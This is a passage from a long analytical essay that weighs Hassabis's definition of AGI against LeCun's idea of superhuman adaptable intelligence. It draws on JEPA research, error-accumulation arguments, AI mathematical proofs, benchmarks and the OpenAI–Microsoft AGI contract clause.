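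Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds where the variables are independent and change with random noise, this guarantee holds only for bell-shaped variables. If a ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a box, its position is not bell-shaped, and the model may put positions in the right order but stretch some distances more than others. They argue that many important variables are roughly bell-shaped because they are sums of many small effects. That seems reasonable for some quantities, but a door is usually open or closed, and objects that collide are not independent. The theorem therefore explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will work in real settings such as a kitchen.

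### Do an LLM's errors compound?

LeCun has another argument against LLMs, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If every token has the same chance e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

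With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. To be right half the time after 50,000 tokens, a model would need an error rate below about 1 in 72,000. Models that reason at length often reach correct answers after writing that much, so either their error rates are extremely low or most of their errors don't make the final answer wrong.

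The argument assumes that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges this, because each token a transformer produces can depend on all the earlier ones. It cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall during a long answer, and points out that taking the most common of several answers often improves accuracy. It also distinguishes critical tokens, on which much of the later text depends, from the rest. If only 10 of 1,000 tokens are critical and each of those 10 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

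Errors can also fail to be independent in a way that helps LeCun. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on simple repetitive tasks and found that accuracy fell off a cliff, usually at a length somewhere between 10 and 300. The models could take in at least 100,000 tokens, so they had not run out of room. The study's explanation is that small errors reinforce one another. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for this effect, in which each earlier error raises the chance of another:

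$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

Here q̄ is the failure rate when all the earlier steps are right, c is the effect of earlier errors, and q on the left is the failure rate at step t. With q̄ at 0.1% and c at 1%, the failure rate reaches about 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has fitted it to data. It also does not allow c to be negative, so it excludes the possibility that earlier errors make a model more careful.

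Much depends on whether a model can correct its earlier errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also finds that quality falls with length, but its analysis assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is strange for code, where the paper suggests measuring error by counting failed tests. A programmer reduces that count by fixing bugs, and an LLM that can run tests may do the same. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) correctly notes that a model cannot take back a token it has written, but the model can still write that the previous line was wrong and continue from there. The paper's remedy is a new way of training LLMs, so some researchers who accept LeCun's diagnosis do not share his conclusion.

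JEPAs have the same problem. To look several steps ahead, a JEPA feeds each predicted embedding back into its predictor, and Maes and colleagues acknowledge that the errors accumulate. To limit this, their system carries out only the first part of a plan before observing the real scene again. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs its code and reads the result. LeCun could reply that a world model needs fewer steps if it plans hierarchically, starting with "go to the airport" and working down to single movements. That might well help, but Maes and colleagues list it as future work. For now, the argument from accumulating errors is a weak reason to prefer JEPAs to LLMs, though it is a good reason to give any system feedback.

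### AMI Labs

AMI Labs has the money to pursue this research. Investors in its March funding round received about 23% of the company, judging by the reported valuation. They include the state investor Temasek and the technology company Sea, according to Singapore EDB. The round was reportedly the largest seed round ever for a European startup, but in early June the company had about a dozen employees and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

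AMI Labs says on its website that generative models have been "astonishingly successful" for language but work poorly on data from cameras and other sensors, much of which is unpredictable. It plans to use its world models in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. Its team includes Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, and Pascale Fung. In July, Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reported Fung's view that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models.

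The company had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. In September, Rabbat described it as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). This is normal for a research company less than a year old, but it still left investors and outsiders with little to judge.

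The published evidence comes mainly from universities. LeCun signed both the LeWorldModel and LeJEPA papers as a professor at New York University, and neither paper lists AMI Labs as an affiliation. The results are therefore better evidence of the promise of JEPAs than of the company's progress. In October, *LeWAM* (2026) extended the approach by combining a JEPA world model with action selection and testing it on physical robots. Planning remained a recognized difficulty, and a November paper, *Search or Scoring?* (2026), investigated why planners that use visual world models fail.

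### Whether the definition favours JEPA

LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, almost four years before he and his co-authors defined SAI, so the definition was not his reason for choosing this research. A later definition can still justify an earlier choice, but this one does not single out JEPA. LLMs also begin their training with self-supervised learning, which Goldfeder and colleagues credit with the rise of GPT models. LLMs can also adapt quickly to some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

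Preferring world models doesn't single out JEPA either. Goldfeder and colleagues name JEPA, Dreamer 4 and Genie 2 as examples of the architectures they favour, and the last two come from Google DeepMind. In LeWorldModel, by contrast, Maes and colleagues class Dreamer 4 and the original Genie as generative models, the kind that JEPA is supposed to improve on. Both descriptions have some basis, because these systems compress each frame before predicting the next but also learn to rebuild the pixels. If they count as a route to SAI, Hassabis's laboratory is also pursuing that route.

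According to the paper, SAI "doesn't dictate a specific architecture," and no single architecture should dominate. The best argument for JEPA is that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, and a system should not waste effort trying to predict it. That argument is separate from the case for SAI, so someone could accept it and still want to build AGI, or accept SAI as the goal and expect LLMs to reach it first.

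SAI could be more useful as a way to test LeCun's choice of JEPAs over LLMs. The LeWorldModel results do not yet provide that test, because they mostly measure how well and how quickly a trained system plans. The system can pursue a goal shown in a new picture without more training, which is a form of adaptation, but it needs new data and another round of training for a new environment. A fairer test would compare how fast a JEPA and an LLM improve when given the same amount of practice on tasks that neither has seen. The LLM might improve faster, and so do better by LeCun's own measure.

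## Why the two men read the same AI results differently

By the end of 2026, a mathematician working with AI had proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, while the best models still gave inconsistent answers to questions that people find easy. Hassabis and LeCun can accept both facts and draw different conclusions. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires one system to have every human cognitive ability, so any remaining gap is a reason not to call a system AGI. LeCun's SAI concerns how fast a system can learn to outdo people, so an impressive skill is only weak evidence of SAI unless we know what it took to acquire.

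### Proving other people's conjectures

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If so, a simple estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

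In August, Anthropic published an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by its LLM, Claude. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a member of staff told Claude to "take a real stab at" the problem. Claude did not settle the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

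On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

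This result earns limited credit under a literal reading of Hassabis's definition. He wants a system that comes up with important conjectures, and this conjecture was Riemann's. Alpöge also chose the problem and the starting point. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him.

A Quanta Magazine report contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

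However, solving a problem this hard also involves much conjecture. A long proof rests on many intermediate statements, and someone has to guess each one before proving it. Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this detail alone would astonish other mathematicians. Claude was making bold guesses, but toward a goal that someone else had set.

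Hassabis wants a system that can also choose the goal, but that ability would be hard to recognize quickly. The Riemann hypothesis became famous over more than a century, as mathematicians found how much depended on it, so an AI could already have stated an equally important conjecture without anyone noticing.

An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem in early December, which is better evidence of what AI can do with little human help. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. Spinning a globe, for example, leaves points on its axis in place and keeps points in the plane of the equator within that plane, so the axis and the plane are both invariant subspaces.

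*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every operator on a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates keeps at least one line in place, which lets mathematicians break the operator into simpler pieces. They had not known whether every operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, must also have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The model constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

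In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof's Lean version, which has fewer than 4,000 lines, and ran it through three proof checkers. It passed all three. Anthropic's researchers had read the proof and improved its presentation, but they credited the argument to the model.

The model also had to work out which answer was right. Per Enflo had set a precedent in the 1980s by building an operator of this kind for Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles, but in 2023 he claimed to have proved that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space. Inventing an object with a required property seems closer to the creativity Hassabis wants than following a known method, but people had again posed the question.

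A third result shows how close such discoveries can be to existing work. In October, an internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions about how slow certain basic computations must be, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of the two computer scientists who wrote up the proof, recognized the approach as one she had suggested to her students years earlier. One of them had tried it on several cases without success. She concluded that two simple prompts, the student's notes, and two published papers would have been enough for already public Claude models to reach the result. This makes the result less original, though still correct, and human mathematicians also often succeed by trying a colleague's idea on one more case.

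Under SAI, all three results show a system exceeding people at something, though none measures how fast the system adapts. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded with Alpöge in November, but a better model, his guidance or more computing time could explain the difference.

LeCun has also proposed a simpler test of intelligence. In a LinkedIn post covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." The Decoder interprets this as the ability to solve new problems without any prior training, which current LLMs supposedly lack.

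Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it looks like a clear case of solving a problem without already knowing how. LeCun could object that the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, but so has every mathematician, and nobody would pass a test that ruled out all prior training. LeCun needs a test in which the kind of task is new, not just the problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued with Chollet about generality in 2017, drew a much broader conclusion from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because they named it in advance, it is hard to argue that AI was merely solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. He expected the methods to work for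 "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, posing good new conjectures may be among the last skills AI masters, because no proof checker can test whether a conjecture is worth years of work.

### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measures the kind of "jaggedness" that Hassabis complained about in February. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the team built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question.

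If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however many times it was asked. If it instead had a 3% chance of failing on any question each time, it would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, because 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. The drop therefore suggests that many of the errors are intermittent, although some of the variants may have been harder.

The models' mistakes on easy questions count against calling them AGI in Hassabis's sense. People also make such mistakes, so how much they count depends on a threshold that Hassabis has not set. The fairest standard would be how consistently people answer the same questions under the same scoring. The selection of questions also makes the models look worse than a random sample of easy ones would.

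The exam has little bearing on SAI, because the models had no chance to practise. But the results fit another of LeCun's views, that language is easy compared with what the senses have to handle. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text. They don't show that a JEPA would do any better on the same pictures.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

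ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what LeCun means by intelligence. It is a set of small, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and offers a few actions, with no instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, so a model cannot get far by recalling what it has read.

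The scoring rewards quick learning. It divides the number of actions people needed on a level by the number the system takes, then squares the result. If people needed 10 actions and the system needs 30, the system scores about 11% on that level instead of 33%.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%. Under this formula, a system could score that low by failing almost every level or by taking more than ten times as many actions as people. Either would be a serious weakness. "People could solve every game" also doesn't mean each person could solve all of them. The launch scores predate the autumn's proofs and don't describe later models.

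A low score here matters under both definitions, because for LeCun it is direct evidence of slow adaptation, and for Hassabis it reflects two of the gaps he named at Davos, learning from a few examples and learning continually. The two men could still disagree about the remedy, since an LLM's low score does not show whether the model needs an additional component or a different foundation.

A high score would be harder to interpret. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, giving it much more relevant practice than a person has. The scoring also counts actions but not computing time, so a model could compute for an hour between moves without losing points. But if an LLM without such training learned unseen games as efficiently as people do, LeCun would have trouble explaining the result away.

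### Cars and household robots

In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, who had written a paper with Goldblum and colleagues on the structure that real problems share, claimed that AI had already passed a common-sense version of AGI. LeCun replied by pointing to robots and cars.

LeCun had made the same argument at Davos, where he specified "level-five" self-driving cars. Under the engineering standard for automated driving, a level-five car can drive itself anywhere a competent person could. A level-four car can operate without a human driver only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis, which were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025, are level four.

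LeCun's choice of level five is demanding but reasonable for his purpose. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Rome and manage. A self-driving car restricted to approved areas can drive but lacks that ability to adapt. People also learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, far less than any autonomous car has needed. Chollet would object that a seventeen-year-old learner already has seventeen years of experience with moving objects. The comparison therefore exaggerates how quickly people learn, though a large gap probably remains.

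The absence of household robots is harder to interpret, because weak hands, high prices or safety rules could explain it as well as a lack of intelligence. But if a robot can load a dishwasher when a person steers it remotely and can't do so on its own, its body is good enough for the job and its software is at fault. When 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote workers guide the robot through chores it could not yet do alone, which suggests that software was at least part of the problem.

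LeCun blames the lack of a world model. Kahn quotes him saying he "cannot imagine" building agentic systems that can't predict the consequences of their actions. But LLM agents already carry out long sequences of steps when they write software, and they can usually run the program, see what went wrong and undo it. LeCun's argument is much stronger for household robots than for software agents, because a robot that drops a glass can't undo that and so has more need to predict the result before it acts.

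No approach has produced a level-five self-driving car, including those based on world models, so the failure isn't specific to LLMs. The physical world is clearly hard for machines, but this doesn't establish which approach will succeed in it.

LeCun's reply to Wilson also compared AI with people, though he and his co-authors advise the field not to benchmark it that way. His examples, driving and housework, matter because ordinary people can do both. He could consistently answer that SAI must be able to exceed people at any human task, so one task that a system cannot learn is enough to disqualify that system. But Wilson had claimed that AI met a common-sense standard, and LeCun's examples refute this only if common sense includes physical skill.

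### The foothills remark

Hassabis struck a very different tone from LeCun in May 2026, when he closed his keynote at Google's I/O developer conference by saying that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to advance so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The Decoder, which described Hassabis as usually restrained, reported that he thought AGI was possible within five years.

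Four months earlier, he had said that AI was "nowhere near" AGI. The statements are compatible, since somebody in the foothills is still a long way from the top, but his emphasis had shifted from what systems lacked in January to where he thought they were heading in May. He made the May remark months before the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem, so they cannot have been his reason for it, though they fit his expectation of rapid progress. The metaphor is too vague to test because it includes no date or specific ability.

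Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini program, took a position between the two men. According to The Decoder, he said he would probably have called today's models AGI if somebody had shown them to him seven years ago, but he thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His first comment helps explain how Wilson could think AI had passed a common-sense standard. Today's models might well meet an informal standard from 2019, but people who work with them every day have learned where they fail.

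Hassabis gives more weight to how fast abilities are improving, while LeCun gives more weight to the abilities that are still missing. A trend is a better guide if the remaining problems resemble those already solved. AI's results in mathematics give Hassabis good reason for optimism about other fields in which a computer can check the answer, but they are much weaker evidence about housework, where practice is slow and a mistake can break something.

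### What the results do to each man's claims

| Result | Under Hassabis's definition of AGI | Under SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, proved with Claude | Strong on problem solving, but Riemann made the conjecture | Exceeds people at one task; adaptation speed unknown |
| Invariant subspace problem, settled by a Claude model | Strong on problem solving, with little human help | Exceeds people at one task; adaptation speed unknown |
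| 86% consistency on easy questions | Counts against, especially on vision | Little bearing, since the exam tests no learning |
| ARC-AGI-3 scores at launch | Count against, because the models learned poorly from experience | Count strongly against, because adaptation was slow |
| Driverless taxis limited to certain areas | Depends on whether physical skill counts | A real skill, but poor at adapting to new places |
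| Household robots that need remote help | Depends on whether physical skill counts | Counts against |

The evidence has weakened LeCun's claim that LLMs succeed "because language is easy". A Lean proof is text, but the Riemann hypothesis was hard because of the mathematics, and people had failed to settle it for 167 years. His claim may still explain LLMs' success on bar exams.

LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate is also weaker now. Claude very probably made many mistakes while producing 17 million correct lines, and Lean's checker helped it find them. The argument now applies mainly to long tasks without such feedback.

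In 2025, LeCun said the industry's route to superintelligence was "never going to work", which now looks overconfident. A system that solves problems generations of experts could not solve is superhuman in at least part of mathematics, though LeCun could reply that he expects machines to have narrow superhuman skills. His claim that LLMs will never reach human-level AI is still open.

The results have not weakened LeCun's claim that LLMs deal badly with the physical world, and their errors in visual perception support it. His view that they adapt poorly to unfamiliar tasks had strong support when ARC-AGI-3 launched, but checking whether it still holds requires newer scores from models without special preparation.

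Hassabis's claim that AI is "nowhere near" AGI has held up poorly for mathematics but better for the whole range of abilities he requires. His complaint about jaggedness has held up well, since the Riemann proof and the failures on easy questions came in the same year. His view that transformers are not a dead end has also held up well, at least for research that a computer can check.

His claim that finding a great conjecture is much harder than proving one is plausible but untested. People had already posed all of the problems that AI settled, which fits his claim but would also be true if researchers had mostly given their models famous problems as an obvious way to show what they can do. The results also don't show whether AGI still needs the one or two breakthroughs he spoke of in January. Anthropic's internal models may contain a new method of that kind, or they may be better versions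 of what existed then.

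## What happens when AGI is used as a milestone

People can disagree about what AGI means for years without much harm, but companies whose contract depends on AGI need to know when it has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract until April 2026. Four months after they announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived.

### Four things to agree on

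Suppose a firm promises its software supplier a bonus once an AI can "do an accountant's job". To avoid a dispute, the two companies need to agree on:

- which tasks count, for example only tax returns, or also calming a client who faces an audit
- how well the AI must do them, for example as well as the average accountant or better than nearly all
- how much time and money it may use, because a perfect tax return is little help if it takes a year or costs $10,000
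- who decides whether the AI has passed.

Hassabis's definition of AGI covers the first two, since it requires every human cognitive ability at the level of the greatest scientists and artists. He sets no limit on time or cost and doesn't say who would judge. The definition may be acceptable as a research goal, but no company could safely base a payment on it.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

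The charter is too vague for that purpose. "Most" work could mean most jobs or most of the wages people earn. Suppose AI outperformed people at all office work, and office workers held 45% of jobs but earned 60% of wages. AI would then meet the definition if work were measured by wages, but not if it were measured by jobs. The charter also doesn't specify who decides whether the definition has been met. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely.

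The contract reportedly contained a more exact test. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the report is right, OpenAI had less freedom to declare AGI than Fortune's description suggests.

A profit target suits a contract because accountants can measure profit. It also accounts for costs, since an AI too expensive to run earns no profit. But it is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions. A system could also match people at every task and still earn little if competitors sold something similar for less.

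On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that would require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
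| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud |

The panel addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI could gain financially by declaring AGI. But OpenAI's announcement did not say what criteria the experts would use. The companies avoided this problem in the case where Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration. Microsoft's models would then be subject to thresholds for computing power, which is much easier to measure than intelligence.

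In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Microsoft's website that the terms had not changed. Two months later, the published terms no longer mentioned AGI. OpenAI's payments would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The companies had already set some rights to end in 2030 and 2032, and in April they gave the payments a fixed end date too.

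OpenAI's April summary mentions neither the panel nor the research methods, so it does not by itself rule out some remaining role for AGI. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that AGI is no longer a contractual trigger, which would mean it no longer affects payments. AGI is still central to the mission in OpenAI's charter.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman made that remark on 3 September 2026, at a press briefing for the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a fuller account from The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter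 asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a blog post by Hermes (2026). The two executives sounded very different, but neither treated AGI as a test that a system could pass or fail.

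Even the definition behind the claim was unclear. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares the claim with the charter's wording about economically valuable work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could be generally smarter than humans and still fail the charter's definition because it had no body and could not clean a hotel room or repair a roof.

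OpenAI supported the launch with examples of Astra formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return from a wage form and booking a tennis court. People pay for these tasks, but a list of successes cannot establish that a system outperforms people at *most* valuable work. That would require testing Astra on a representative sample of paid work, preferably chosen by someone other than OpenAI, and reporting its failures as well as its successes.

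Letting users decide also makes the claim almost impossible to refute. An accountant and a plumber could try the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both be right about their own work.

Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. By September, OpenAI could talk about an AGI era without such consequences. Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. Brockman may well have been sincere, but a claim made without such consequences is weaker evidence than one that an independent panel has to check.

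### The argument in Nature

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego had already made a more careful case. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, argued that current LLMs are generally intelligent. Johnson, writing for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, set out the main steps:

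1. People have general intelligence, which informally means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. No person is perfect or masters every field, and few make revolutionary discoveries, so it is unfair to require these things of a machine.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. LLMs perform well across many domains, including mathematics, language and practical reasoning.
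5. By the standard we apply to people, LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers. The first covers ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In one experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human. The second, expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have reached the first two tiers.

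Hassabis could accept all of this evidence and still deny that AGI has arrived, because his Einstein test belongs in the third tier. He disagrees with Chen and colleagues mainly about the level of performance AGI requires. They say that individual people are generally intelligent without being Einstein, while he wants AGI to do everything the human brain has ever shown it can do. Their standard is closer to how people normally use the word "intelligent".

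Chen and colleagues say that no "bright line" separates general intelligence from its absence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. If so, AGI is less useful as a milestone, and a contract could not use their argument to fix a date for it. A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), goes a little further and suggests that the answer to the question in their title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

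Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that high scores on known tests are not evidence of flexibility in new situations. They describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but only the people became less confident when the evidence was thin. They also play down AI's solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems, partly because some of these had stayed open through obscurity. Obscurity does not explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, since it was already famous when Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

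They are right that a system can do well on a test and badly in slightly different conditions. But they also criticize definitions based on behaviour, while citing Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of what AGI originally meant. That measure is based entirely on behaviour, since an agent's score depends only on the rewards its actions earn. The overconfidence in the news experiment is also behaviour, and a better test could be designed to detect it.

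Others think a system's inner workings matter as well as its behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature argument to functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that an enormous table could list a good answer to every possible input without being intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table for every string of 100 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replied that the size doesn't matter, which is true if the question is whether behaviour *defines* intelligence. But Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and a model far too small to store all its answers must be working many of them out somehow.

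In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. He argues that engineers already know that LLMs work by statistically predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any intelligence. No computer program could pass this test, however capable it was, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. People would also fail the test if scientists fully explained the brain.

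Chen and colleagues' view of learning conflicts most directly with LeCun's. Critics complain that LLMs need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took only one. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably also learn the next game sooner. That difference doesn't matter to someone who needs a chess player today, but it does to someone who needs a worker for jobs that do not yet exist. SAI measures this ability to learn quickly.

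### Levels and scores

A graded measure avoids the need for a single cutoff. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance and generality. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. In the version of their table reproduced by ESSEC Metalab, the original ChatGPT is an Emerging AGI, while smart speakers such as Siri are Competent but narrow.

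This makes it easy to say that a system is excellent at one thing and mediocre at most others. But "skilled adults" is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because it refers only to people who already have the skill. A system would have to translate as well as a typical translator, analyze contracts as well as a typical lawyer, and so on for most cognitive tasks. Few people reach that level in more than one or two fields, so even a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any person. As with OpenAI's charter, it is also unclear how to count tasks to decide what qualifies as "most."

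Hendrycks and colleagues fix the list of abilities in advance. By their definition, an AGI has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and is at least as good at each. They took their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which results tended to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

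| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models. The 57% is therefore a 2025 score and is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or other recent systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a newer model, but different graders may reach different totals.

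Each ability is divided into parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and understanding other people's minds, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the adaptation point. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out a hidden rule and is told only "right" or "wrong" after each card.

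*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims that AGI has arrived, notes that fixing the list of abilities in advance prevents anyone from quietly dropping one after a system fails at it. But the total score depends on how the abilities are weighted, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights could be reasonable. Counting long-term memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 52%.

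*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of an average because it can hide the complete absence of an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. A score that followed this comparison closely would multiply the ability scores or take the lowest, and GPT-5 would get zero either way. Zero would be too harsh for a model that people found useful, but it fits the idea of AGI better than GPT-5's average of 57% does.

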